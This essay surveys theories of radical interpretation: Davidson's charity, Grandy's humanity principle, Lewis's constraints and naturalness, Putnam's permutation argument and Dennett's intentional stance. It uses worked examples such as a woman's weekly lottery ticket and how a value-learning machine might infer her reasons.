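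Malpas argues in *Davidson's Holism* that indeterminacy arises because each attitude depends on its relations to the others, and nothing outside the whole system fixes those relations. The causes of a belief help show what it is about only if the interpreter already has views about which causes matter to the speaker. If two assignments of attitudes are equally coherent, the interpreter has no independent reason to prefer one.

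Michael Dummett objected that holism would make languages impossible to learn, since a child would have to understand everything at once. Malpas replies that interpretation is always local. He can understand what his greengrocer tells him about apples without a theory of everything she thinks. Jerry Fodor's objection is harder to answer. He wanted a science of the mind with laws about what people who share a belief tend to do. If the content of a belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, two people would hardly ever share one. A holist can answer that the two people's beliefs need only be similar enough, but then has to explain what makes them similar when so many of their other beliefs differ.

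### Is charity optional?

Davidson told Ernest Lepore in an interview that "charity" was a misnomer, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, charity is a presupposition of all interpretation. Davidson did not regard it as a rule of thumb that an interpreter could drop when it failed, although an interpreter can withdraw any particular belief he has attributed.

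One reason to think interpretation requires charity is that mistakes need a background of true belief. Suppose an interpreter reports that some villagers have many beliefs about rabbits, but think rabbits are grey, motionless and good for building walls. We would naturally conclude that these beliefs are about stones. If he reported that they were equally wrong about everything else, we would doubt that he had understood any of their beliefs. Much the same is true of logic. If someone accepted and rejected the same sentences at random from one moment to the next, Davidson would say there was nothing to interpret, rather than that she was an extremely irrational believer.

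It follows that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, and Davidson used this to answer sceptics who wonder whether the world is anything like we think it is. Ludwig draws the further consequence that creatures in the same internal physical state would have radically different thoughts if one had to interpret them in radically different surroundings.

These are large conclusions to draw from a method of interpretation. Astronomers have to assume that the laws of physics hold in distant galaxies in order to study them, but that doesn't make the assumption true. The example of the villagers has some force without any appeal to what interpreters need, but it shows only that a person must have some true beliefs about rabbits to have false ones, not that most of her beliefs must be true. For that stronger conclusion, Davidson relies on the premise that an interpreter could in principle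 discover whatever a speaker means and believes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that Davidson gives little explicit justification for his view of interpretation, and that the justification he does give depends on that view.

Kathrin Glüer grants for the sake of argument that charity determines what people mean, and asks what kind of truth this would be. Davidson thought it was a conceptual truth that we can know without investigation, much as we know that bachelors are unmarried. That is hard to reconcile with the view of knowledge he took from Quine, who denied that there are any such truths. Glüer thinks there are also independent reasons to treat charity as an empirical truth. It could still be necessary, just as many philosophers think water is necessarily H₂O even though chemists had to discover this. But she concludes that our intuitions may support only a weaker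 claim, that charity is necessary given the laws of psychology. If so, an interpreter can rely on charity with people, but Davidson can't use it to show that no possible thinker could be wrong about nearly everything.

Pagin, in *Radical Interpretation and Pragmatic Enrichment*, raises a different problem, which he thinks he can solve. People often accept or reject a sentence because of what it conveys rather than what it literally means. A man who has eaten nothing since yesterday may reject "I have eaten", although the sentence is literally true of anyone who has ever eaten. An interpreter who applied charity to his answers might conclude that it means "I have eaten recently". That interpretation would be wrong, even though the man's beliefs about his meals are true and the interpreter has been as charitable as Davidson requires.

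### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Charity still leaves an interpreter with choices. He can often treat a speaker either as mistaken or as meaning something unusual by her words. He can also take a word to refer to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is a rabbit there are both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson leaves less open than Quine does, partly because he requires the interpreter to read the structure of standard logic into every language.

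Quine inferred that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. Davidson agreed that nothing singles out one interpretation as the correct one, but he identified meaning with the structure that all acceptable interpretations share. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson as saying that Quine had weaned philosophers off the "myth of meanings" and that they could now ask what is invariant.

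Davidson compared interpretation to measuring temperature, where people who use different scales do not disagree about how warm the room is. He thought that interpreters use their own sentences much as physicists use numbers. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, describes the resulting view, on which attributing a belief to someone means specifying her psychological state by its location in a "measurement space". Davidson made the same point about the strength of desires. If 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. Multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, and in both sets the middle option lies halfway between the others.

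The analogy depends on there being a conversion. For temperature it is

°F = 1.8 × °C + 32.

Anyone who knows this formula can convert a reading from one scale to the other without measuring again. The formula also lets us distinguish facts about temperature from facts about the scale. A room at 20°C is warmer than a room at 10°C on both scales. But in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, so it makes no sense to say that the first room is twice as hot as the second.

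Quine's example of rabbits and rabbit parts passes this test fairly well, because his linguist could write a table converting one dictionary into the other without changing the truth values of the speakers' sentences.

The comparison with temperature scales works less well for rival assignments of belief and desire. Suppose a woman takes a herbal pill every winter morning. On one interpretation, she wants to avoid colds and falsely believes that the pill prevents them. On another, she knows it does nothing but enjoys the ritual. Normally we could find out which is right by asking her, or by showing her a clinical trial and seeing whether she stopped, but Davidson's interpreter has to interpret her answers too. Suppose that each interpretation makes up for the difference by adjusting her other beliefs and the meanings of her words, so that both fit everything she would ever say or do equally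 well. Nobody has shown that such a pair exists. If the two interpretations differ only as temperature scales do, then whether she is wrong about the pill depends on the interpretation and isn't a fact about her, just as whether one room is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale.

Davidson could reply that we should label each attribution with its interpretation, as we write "F" or "C" after a temperature. That would remove the contradiction, but a friend of hers still wouldn't know what to do. On the first interpretation he should tell her about the trial, and on the second he might buy her another box. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit makes no such difference, since a heater set to 20°C warms a room as much as one set to 68°F.

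A difference between two descriptions can also matter even when one converts exactly into the other. Reversing the sign of every value turns the sensible umbrella carrier into a perverse one who wants to get soaked, and someone trying to help would do opposite things depending on which description they accepted. Davidson can reject the perverse description for violating charity, but he can't dismiss it as the sensible one in another notation.

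*Measuring the mental* (2016) defends the analogy with measurement against several objections and notes that Davidson used it to extend Quine's indeterminacy from language to all mental states. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about which sentences are true, and concludes that measurement has an equivalent of both. But even if the parallel is exact, the truth of some of a person's beliefs would depend on a choice of scale, which is hard to call harmless. Dennett, too, thinks the analogy makes the differences between interpretations look smaller than they can be.

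Ludwig objects to the analogy on other grounds. Numbers work as a scale because they have more structure than temperatures do, and we can ignore the surplus. Similarly, if a dog wags its tail at the sound of a car, we might say it thinks its master is home, or that it thinks its provider is home. Both descriptions keep track of what the dog does, and the distinction between them is ours. (Davidson would not have endorsed this example, because he denied that dogs have beliefs.) But another person may have a language as rich as our own and draw the same distinctions we do. The interpreter is also a speaker whom others have to interpret, so if behaviour leaves the meanings of her words open, it leaves the meanings of his open too. He therefore can't assume that his language has surplus structure that hers lacks.

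Davidson later tried to narrow the choices by adding a second person. He suggested that when two people respond to something in the same way, each is thinking about the common cause of their responses. Ludwig answers that when two people watch the news on television, their responses have many common causes, including the screen, the signal and events in some distant city. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that radical interpretation as Davidson conceived it is not possible, and Rawling agrees. In practice an interpreter would settle on the distant city, because he knows what people like himself find interesting. Ludwig accepts that this knowledge would rule out most of the other candidates. But the interpreter is then relying on what he knows of his own mind, and not only on what an outside observer can see.

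## Charity or humanity: which errors an interpreter should expect

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that people are mostly right. Everyone makes some mistakes, though, and the interpreter has to decide which ones to attribute. Under a rival principle, the principle of humanity, the interpreter should attribute beliefs, desires and errors that we can understand someone in that person's position having. The two principles usually lead to the same interpretation, but they differ when a mistake would be easy to understand and a true belief would be a matter of luck.

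### From Caesar to the man with the martini

Neil Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, in a paper about how names refer. Siantonas (2023) retells his example in *Knowledge and Content*. A man named Charles makes five claims about someone he calls "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and married Boudica. We understand the rest of Charles's words but know no Roman history, so we examine every individual in the universe. We find that one man fits the first four claims and a different man married Boudica. Wilson takes "Caesar" to refer to whoever makes the most of Charles's statements true, which is Julius Caesar, with four against the other man's one.

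Wilson did not ask how Charles came by his true statements. His count of them would be the same in Siantonas's example, where Charles memorised eight sentences about Caesar in his youth, half of them false, and was lucky enough to forget most of the false ones.

Quine had a different reason for charity, which was that bad translation is more likely than extreme silliness. Siantonas compares this to Hume's argument that a report of a miracle is more likely to be false than the miracle is to be real. On Quine's reasoning, an interpreter should avoid attributing improbable errors, but many errors are not improbable. It would be astonishing if a whole village accepted "*p* and not *p*", but not if it had the wrong theory of the stars.

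Davidson put more weight on truth. He doubted that people in antiquity believed the earth was flat, since someone so wrong about the earth may not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle named people who believed the earth was flat and argued against them. The belief was a reasonable mistake until someone had compared the stars visible from distant places.

Richard Grandy made understandable mistakes central when he proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. He thought we translate people mainly to predict what they will do. We don't know their beliefs and desires in advance, but we know how our own fit together, so we can ask what we would think, say and do in their position. A translation that connects someone's beliefs and desires too strangely is no use for prediction. Siantonas imagines a man who wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will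 halve Leeds United's shots on goal, and nobody could guess what such a man will do next.

In Grandy's best-known example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul's remark to be true should take it to be about the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity will take it to be about the man in front of Paul, and so as false, because in Paul's place we would have no opinions about a stranger in the garden but might easily mistake someone for a philosopher. Grandy is surely right to prefer attributing to Paul an error we can explain over a true belief we can't.

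It is less clear that the example refutes charity. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, notes that a defender of charity could reply to such examples that an interpreter should look for the general rule by which people use an expression, not judge one remark in isolation. If Paul uses "the man with a martini" for someone he can see, more of his remarks will be true over many parties than if he uses it for someone in the garden. But even more would be true if the phrase referred each time to whichever martini drinker made the remark true, so a defender of charity needs a further reason to reject that rule.

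### Knowledge and reasons

In *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, Timothy Williamson rejects Davidson's version of charity and proposes that interpretation should maximise knowledge instead of truth. His main example, which McGlynn discusses, resembles Grandy's. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many beliefs about "her" character and history. All are false of Celia but happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never met or heard of. Maximising true belief would mean interpreting Emanuel as thinking about Elsie, whereas maximising knowledge means interpreting him as thinking about Celia, because he knows that she is standing in front of him and his beliefs would be true of Elsie only by luck.

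McGlynn agrees that Emanuel is thinking about Celia but doubts that knowledge explains why. Suppose he is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror without realising it. Then "She is standing in front of me" is false too, and if he forms no other beliefs from what he sees, he knows nothing about her. Yet he still seems to be thinking about her. Siantonas suggests it might help to look instead for the interpretation on which a person is best *disposed* to know things. Looking at people is generally a good way to learn about them, even though it fails in this case.

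Robert Williams wants the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that make people as responsive to reasons as possible. Siantonas illustrates the problem this is meant to solve by describing someone who keeps checking a sports website. He may want the football scores and think the site reports them, or he may want anteaters to belch and think that loading the page makes them do it. Either combination of belief and desire would explain his visits, but nothing in his experience gives him a reason to think that loading the page affects anteaters.

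People who respond well to reasons can still be wrong. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses a case from Imogen Dickie in which a demon with a tennis racquet secretly changes the direction of balls. Sally sees a pattern and concludes that all red balls turn upwards. Williams considers her belief justified because she reasoned well from misleading data. An interpreter who follows him can therefore attribute this false belief to her without treating her as less rational.

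*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, reports Anandi Hattiangadi's objection that Williams's proposal still leaves people's beliefs and desires underdetermined. The woman with the umbrella shows how this might happen. If the forecasts conflict, she could reasonably put the chance of rain at 0.3 and hate getting wet, or put it at 0.6 and mind getting wet half as much. Both accounts of why she takes the umbrella make her responsive to reasons.

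### The weekly lottery ticket

Every Friday Nora pays $2 for a lottery ticket that has one chance in ten million of winning $10 million. The ticket's average return is $1. Suppose, for simplicity, that she values money in proportion to the amount. She may overrate the odds and want the money. If she thinks her chance is one in four million, the ticket is worth $2.50 to her. Or she may know the odds and enjoy playing. If she gets $1.50 worth of fun from it, the ticket is again worth $2.50 to her. Both explanations predict that she will buy.

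An interpreter can treat charity and humanity as prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities he gives to each interpretation before seeing any behaviour. (Davidson would resist this, since he thinks charity is a condition of having beliefs at all, not an estimate of how often people are wrong.) A charitable interpreter might give a probability of 0.1 to Nora's overrating the odds and 0.9 to her enjoying the game. An interpreter guided by humanity might reflect that many of us would overrate our chances after years of seeing winners on television, and choose 0.6 and 0.4. The numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule says how to revise them:

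new odds = prior odds × (probability of the purchases if she overrates her chances / probability of the purchases if she enjoys playing).

If she has a 0.95 chance of buying a ticket in any given week on either interpretation, the ratio after a year of purchases is (0.95 / 0.95)⁵², which is 1. The charitable interpreter is still at 0.1 and 0.9, and the other at 0.6 and 0.4, so each one's probabilities come entirely from the principle he started with.

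A different lottery might be more informative. Suppose the jackpot doubles and the price rises to $4. The ticket is now worth $5 to Nora if she overrates the odds, but only $3.50 if she knows them and gets her usual $1.50 of fun. Suppose also that the probability of her buying it is 0.95 if she overrates the odds and 0.05 if she knows them. If she buys it, the charitable interpreter's probability that she overrates the odds rises from 0.1 to about 0.68, and the other interpreter's rises from 0.6 to about 0.97.

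But the charitable interpreter can suppose that Nora enjoys dreaming about a large jackpot more than a small one. If her enjoyment grows in proportion to the prize, the two explanations predict the same purchases at every jackpot and ticket price. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe a similar problem in the decision theory that Davidson and Lewis relied on, where preferences determine the product of a probability and a value but not either one separately. Telling Nora the real odds would be a better test, at least for someone who already understands her language. If she is shocked and stops buying tickets, she probably overestimated her chances.

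### The case against charity

A charitable interpreter tends to overlook real mistakes. If Nora's brother is confident that she plays for fun, he has no reason to mention the odds, and she may go on spending money because she misunderstands them.

Colin McGinn gave an extreme example in 1986, a brain in a vat connected to a device that turns its activity into speech. The brain produces the sentence "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode stimulates a certain part of it, though nothing round and red is ever nearby. Because Davidson's method matches sentences to the conditions in which a speaker holds them true, it seems to imply that the sentence is about the electrode and that the brain is right. McGinn finds this incredible, because an ordinary person's brain could be in the same state and she would be thinking about a round red thing. He thinks the interpreter should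 instead work out what the brain is experiencing and assume that it trusts its experience, which would make the brain wrong about almost everything.

Davidson's defenders can reply that the brain has never encountered anything round or red, so it is not obvious how the brain could be thinking about such things. For everyday cases like Nora's, they can reply more simply that charity allows for intelligible mistakes. That seems right, but an interpreter then needs a way to determine which mistakes are intelligible, which the principle of humanity was meant to provide.

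### The case against humanity

The principle of humanity makes the interpreter the standard for everyone else. Stephen Stich objected that if we describe other people's minds by their similarity to our own, we will misdescribe those who are unlike us. An interpreter who has never felt religious devotion may conclude that a hermit living on bread and water is hiding from his creditors.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, citing Eriksson and Hájek, point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person differently, even if all of them were charitable. One of Nora's colleagues plays the lottery himself and assumes she enjoys it. Another once believed in lucky numbers and assumes she does too. A third buys a ticket only because the rest of the office does, and thinks she is afraid of being the only one left out if they win. If there is a fact about why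 Nora plays, interpreting her charitably is not enough to determine what it is.

Grandy could answer that the colleagues are applying his principle badly. They should ask what they would believe and want if they had Nora's history instead of their own, and the more they learn about her, the more they should agree. This answer helps only up to a point, because an interpreter who imagined having all of Nora's experiences and her whole temperament would have nothing of his own left to consult. He has to keep some of his own psychology, and the three colleagues may differ in what they keep.

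Another reply is to take the interpreter out of the principle. In his later work Lewis tied interpretation to what is rational for a person given what she has perceived, and Williams ties it to her reasons. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends Lewis and argues that several common objections to his theory rest on misunderstandings. But these views need an account of what counts as a good reason, and Siantonas observes that Williams tries to stay mostly neutral about that. Such an account matters for interpreting Nora, who has seen many lottery winners on television and hardly any losers. If she overrates her chances, she may be reasoning badly or, like Sally, reasoning well from misleading data.

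One could also base the prior on how often people actually misjudge odds, instead of on anyone's imagination. I think this is the most promising reply for practical purposes, but it is incomplete, because finding out how often people misjudge odds already involves interpreting them.

### Unusual people and value learners

Suppose a value learner manages Nora's money and can either buy her ticket or put the $2 into savings. If she overrates the odds, saving makes her $1 better off each week, because the ticket is really worth only $1 to her. If she enjoys playing, saving makes her 50 cents worse off, because she loses a ticket worth $2.50 to her and keeps $2. The expected benefit of saving is therefore:

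- with the charity prior, 0.1 × $1 − 0.9 × $0.50 = −$0.35
- with the humanity prior, 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.40

Given the same observations of the woman's behavior, a machine with the charity prior buys the ticket and one with the humanity prior doesn't.

Engineers who assume that people are noisily rational have in effect chosen a form of charity. Their machines will tend to explain unusual behaviour by unusual desires. If a man with a serious infection refuses antibiotics because he has read that they are poisonous, the machine may infer that he doesn't much mind being ill and stop offering them. A machine with a humanity prior would be more likely to attribute a false belief to him and show him some evidence.

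The humanity prior does worse with a man who gives most of his salary to strangers overseas and knows exactly what he is doing. If the machine learns which desires are understandable from records of how most people spend their money, it will assign a low probability to his wanting this. It may infer that he has misread his bank balance and block the payments.

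## Lewis: enough constraints leave almost nothing open

An interpreter who relies on charity or humanity alone will often be left with several interpretations. David Lewis thought that common sense supplies many more constraints on what a person can believe, want and mean. He expected these constraints together to leave hardly any room for two conflicting interpretations to both be correct.

### The Karl problem

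In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, what has happened to him in the past, and how all these things depend on one another. The problem is to work out his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. For example, we want to know whether Karl believes that snow is white, and whether "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses something he believes. Lewis writes Karl's sentences in Pig Latin.

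Nobody will ever have this much information, but Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, not offering anthropologists a method. He assumed that the physical facts do this to the extent that anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. Lewis thus draws on more facts than Quine, who counted only what speakers are disposed to accept and reject.

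Lewis takes his constraints from what he calls our general theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to one another, to perception and to action. He thinks these platitudes also define belief and desire, so that nothing could be Karl's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conformed to them. He lists six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led. We should attribute to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training, so Lewis's version is already close to the principle of humanity.
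- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, no alternative should have a higher expected utility for him, meaning the value of its possible results weighted by how likely he thinks they are.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect this of one another. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and he believes there is one when he hears it.
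- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that some of these might be redundant and that he might have overlooked others.

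### Attitudes first, language afterwards

Lewis would begin with Karl's behaviour and life history, and use Rationalization and Charity to work out what Karl believes and wants. At this stage he would treat Karl's speech as behaviour like any other. He would then look at the beliefs and desires that concern speech, and use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's sentences mean. Triangle then gives Karl's beliefs and desires as Karl would express them. Manifestation follows from the other principles, so it needs no separate step.

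Davidson works in nearly the opposite order. He starts with the sentences a speaker holds true and solves for belief and meaning together, using the principles Lewis calls Charity, Generativity and Triangle. Lewis suspected that this smaller problem might have many solutions even if the full problem has only one. Suppose the speaker says "Gavagai" as a hare runs past, then sets the snare she uses for rabbits and is startled to find a hare in it. She probably took the animal for a rabbit, whatever her word means. Davidson's interpreter could notice her behavior too, but Lewis thought Davidson's method put too much emphasis on language and too little on what people do when they are not talking.

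### The credo

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. He conceded to Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the words in them refer to. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. A compulsive thief, for example, may have desires so confused that no single account of them is best.

But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still attribute different beliefs or desires to Karl. Nobody had given a convincing example of this. If you prove that the known constraints allow two such solutions, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". Lewis called this his credo and defended it only by saying that he would sooner believe that philosophers had misconceived the whole problem.

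### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis (1983) corrected the article in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers*. He now thought it was a mistake to interpret Karl in isolation, and that we should first find out which physical states play the role of which beliefs and desires in people generally, then see which of those states Karl is in.

Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a 58C, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose this state has different effects in one defective machine. Someone who studied only that machine would have no reason to associate the state with that number. Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in a 58C. In the same way, Karl might want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that is a desire for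 fame in most people.

This allows Lewis to say that a person's behaviour can be systematically out of line with what he wants, which is hard to say from his behaviour alone. One objection is that what Karl wants then depends partly on what goes on inside other people. Lewis took it seriously and replied that such exceptions must be rare. His answer also assumes that people are physically similar enough to share these states. He admitted that human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl, as he is and as he might have been.

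In the postscript, Lewis also considers what would follow if two schemes for interpreting a kind tied for best. Karl's attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. Suppose that on both schemes Karl wants to win a prize, but on one he wants it for the fame and on the other he wants it to please his father. Lewis suggests that we could attribute to Karl only what the schemes agree on, his wish to win. More daringly, we could say that he wants both to be famous and to please his father.

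### Green, grue and a saucer of mud

In another paper from 1983, Lewis argued that quite different beliefs and desires can fit all of a person's evidence and behaviour. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, illustrates the argument with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. In a simplified version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it, or if it is blue and nobody ever does. Every emerald that anyone has examined is therefore both green and grue.

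Suppose Karl pays 2 to protect a deposit of emeralds that nobody will ever dig up, because he likes to think of them lying there green. A rival interpretation reverses both what he expects and what he likes:

| Colour of the buried emeralds | Probability (ordinary) | Value (ordinary) | Probability (rival) | Value (rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 10 |

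Protecting the deposit is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to him on both interpretations, so he pays. The same trick works generally. Let *f* swap possible worlds in which Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way, and for any set of worlds *S* let

new probability of *f*(*S*) = old probability of *S*

new value of *f*(*S*) = old value of *S*.

The new probabilities and values then make as much sense of his behaviour as the old ones did.

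In *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, Schwarz doubts that much indeterminacy would remain if we also considered other actual and possible people in the same state as Karl, since the difference between green and grue should show up in some of them. That would rule out cruder rival interpretations, but one on which Karl expects emeralds to be green whenever anyone looks at them and blue otherwise seems to fit those other people too.

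Lewis's solution was to prefer interpretations on which people's beliefs and desires concern natural properties. A property is natural to the extent that it marks a real similarity between things, as green does and grue does not. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) treats naturalness as a matter of degree. Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge are the most natural. Among less natural properties, being silver ranks above being metal, followed by being green and then being grue.

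He had other principles, including one about basic, or intrinsic, desires. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) describes Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She could be doing so because she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering the soup is how to get one. Elliott quotes Lewis's reply that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". We should therefore presume that Mary has no such craving, although Lewis allowed that such presumptions can be wrong.

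### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument raises a similar problem about words. Suppose we pair off the things in the universe, let every name refer to the partner of the thing it normally refers to, and let every predicate apply to the partners of the things it normally applies to. The same sentences will still be true. For example, if we swap Paris with a teapot and leave everything else alone, "Paris" refers to the teapot, and "city" applies to the teapot and to every city except Paris, so "Paris is a city" is still true. "Paris is larger than Rome" also stays true if we adjust "larger than" in the same way.

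Putnam used arguments of this kind to conclude that if the correct interpretation of our words is whichever one makes our total theory of the world true, an ideal theory could not turn out to be false, because almost any consistent theory has such an interpretation. Lewis found this unbelievable and concluded that something else must constrain what words refer to. He proposed naturalness, which counts against letting "city" apply to a teapot and every city but one.

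Putnam objected that a theory of natural properties is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret its words too. Lewis answered that an interpretation must actually assign natural properties to words, not just make the sentence "words refer to natural properties" true. This seems right, since we can't make a weak bridge strong by reinterpreting "strong" so that "the bridge is strong" is true. But Lewis conceded in a footnote that naturalness hardly helps with Quine's example, since rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

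### How much did Lewis rely on naturalness?

Theodore Sider and others attribute to Lewis the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reads Lewis as applying a similar idea to a whole language at once. On this reading, the correct interpretation assigns fairly natural properties to a speaker's words and comes as close as possible to making all her beliefs true.

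Schwarz thinks this misrepresents Lewis, who says in *Putnam's Paradox* that he is discussing words on Putnam's terms and that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires. Lewis based his own theory of language on conventions and had largely completed it before he took up naturalness. Schwarz adds that Lewis often defended theories he did not hold, and thinks he could have given up naturalness without much loss. The saucer of mud example supports this view, because mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so some other principle must rule out wanting mud.

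Weatherson takes a middle position. He thinks naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, which in turn affects what we should interpret people as believing and so what their words mean. He uses this to answer a 2007 objection from Robert Williams. If a word's meaning depended only on its use and on naturalness, "The beer is in the fridge" might turn out to be about a mathematical structure, because some mathematical structures are very natural. But when O'Leary says it, Daniels walks to the fridge, which makes sense if Daniels now believes there is beer in it but not if he has just learned some mathematics.

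Weatherson also points out that the properties we can reasonably generalise about need not be the ones that matter to physics. Colours matter little to physics, yet someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green. He argues that interpretation depends on which properties we can reasonably generalise about.

Elliott considers naturalness mostly a distraction. On his reconstruction, Lewis's theory consists mainly of principles of fit, which concern what typically causes a mental state and what it typically causes. They also cover what people would do if they had different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he is in a state that would make him run away if he did. The principles about mud and grue belong to a second group, which serves mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott also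 denies that Lewis wanted to interpret people as being as rational as possible, or that his theory depends on theorems that derive beliefs and desires from preferences.

Elliott's reconstruction has the advantage of drawing on Lewis's letters and later papers, in which Lewis called the 1974 article too behaviouristic. It also makes the theory more plausible, since a person's reactions to new evidence can settle many cases without appeal to naturalness. On Elliott's reading, the correct interpretation of Nora depends partly on how she would react to learning the real odds of her weekly lottery ticket, even if nobody ever tells her.

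### Do we find the constraints or stipulate them?

Lewis's credo makes his position very hard to refute, because he would take any two perfect but conflicting interpretations as a sign that a constraint was missing. But if philosophers could add a constraint whenever two interpretations tied, their decision, rather than anything about Karl, would make one interpretation correct.

Lewis can answer that the constraints already belong to common sense. Elliott compares our knowledge of them to our knowledge of grammar, whose rules we can follow without being able to state them. He quotes a letter in which Lewis says that an ordinary person need only be able to recognise the principles, once they are explained, as what he believed all along. Such recognition gives us a test of whether we have found a constraint or made one up. The presumption against craving mud seems to pass, since most people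 would be baffled by such a craving and look for a further reason behind it.

But common sense may not contain enough constraints to settle every case. Suppose Nora learns the real odds, looks a little disappointed, and afterwards buys a ticket every other week. Various mixtures of misjudgement and enjoyment would explain this, and no platitude about people determines which is correct. Lewis would not have minded, because he never expected common sense to be precise. In *Naming the Colours* he says that this kind of indecision about colour words is harmless within limits. It might not be harmless in Nora's case, since a friend deciding whether to talk her out of buying tickets needs to know how much of her spending is due to a mistake.

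### Does naturalness help with desires?

We have good reason to expect people's beliefs to favour green over grue. As Weatherson argues, if it were equally reasonable to generalise about any property, seeing green emeralds would support every prediction about the next emerald equally well, and nobody could learn from experience. This argument does not apply to desires, because someone who wants buried emeralds to be blue need not be reasoning badly, as Hume would agree.

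People also care about things that are not natural kinds. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy, although the two rings have all the same natural properties. A football fan may go on supporting a club after every player has left. Lewis could say that these desires come from more basic ones, such as the widow's love for her husband, but she loved one particular man and would not have accepted a perfect copy of him either. If fit comes first, as Elliott thinks, we can tell what she values from her refusals without any help from naturalness.

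One of Lewis's examples of an ineligible desire, which Elliott repeats, is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. This desire is bizarre. Many people want not to work between sunset on Friday and nightfall on Saturday, which also depends on the calendar and is no more natural in terms of physics, but we understand that desire because we know something about religion and family life. A desire seems to be intelligible because of its place among the things people care about, rather than because the things desired are similar in nature.

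Relying on this knowledge has its own risks. Some people, particularly during pregnancy, crave earth and eat it, a condition doctors call pica. Lewis could accept such cases, since he allowed that strong evidence can override his presumptions. But when two interpretations fit everything a person would ever do, no further evidence can override the presumptions. Lewis held that the best scheme of interpretation is automatically the correct one. So if a woman's behaviour fitted an ordinary desire and a very strange one equally well, an interpreter who attributed the ordinary desire to her would be right by definition.

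## Dennett: two rival interpretations can both be right

Daniel Dennett thought that two conflicting interpretations of a person could tie for best, and that both would then be right. He took beliefs and desires to be patterns in what people do, and the same behaviour can contain more than one pattern. Lewis expected such ties to be very rare.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to know its next move. You could measure the voltages in its circuits and calculate the move from the laws of physics. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the physical stance. You could instead find out how the program works and assume that the machine will run it properly, which is the design stance. This takes less work, but it fails if the machine breaks, and to predict what a computer full of liquid helium would do, you would have to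 go back to physics. Or you could assume that the computer knows the position and wants to win, and look for its best move. This is the intentional stance. It often won't give you the exact move, but it may narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

The intentional stance works the same way for people. An interpreter works out what a person ought to believe, given what she has seen and heard, and what she ought to want, given her needs. He then expects her to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to her every truth relevant to her interests that her experience has made available. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. If a man watched someone load a gun and later said he didn't know it was loaded, we would want a very good explanation before we believed him.

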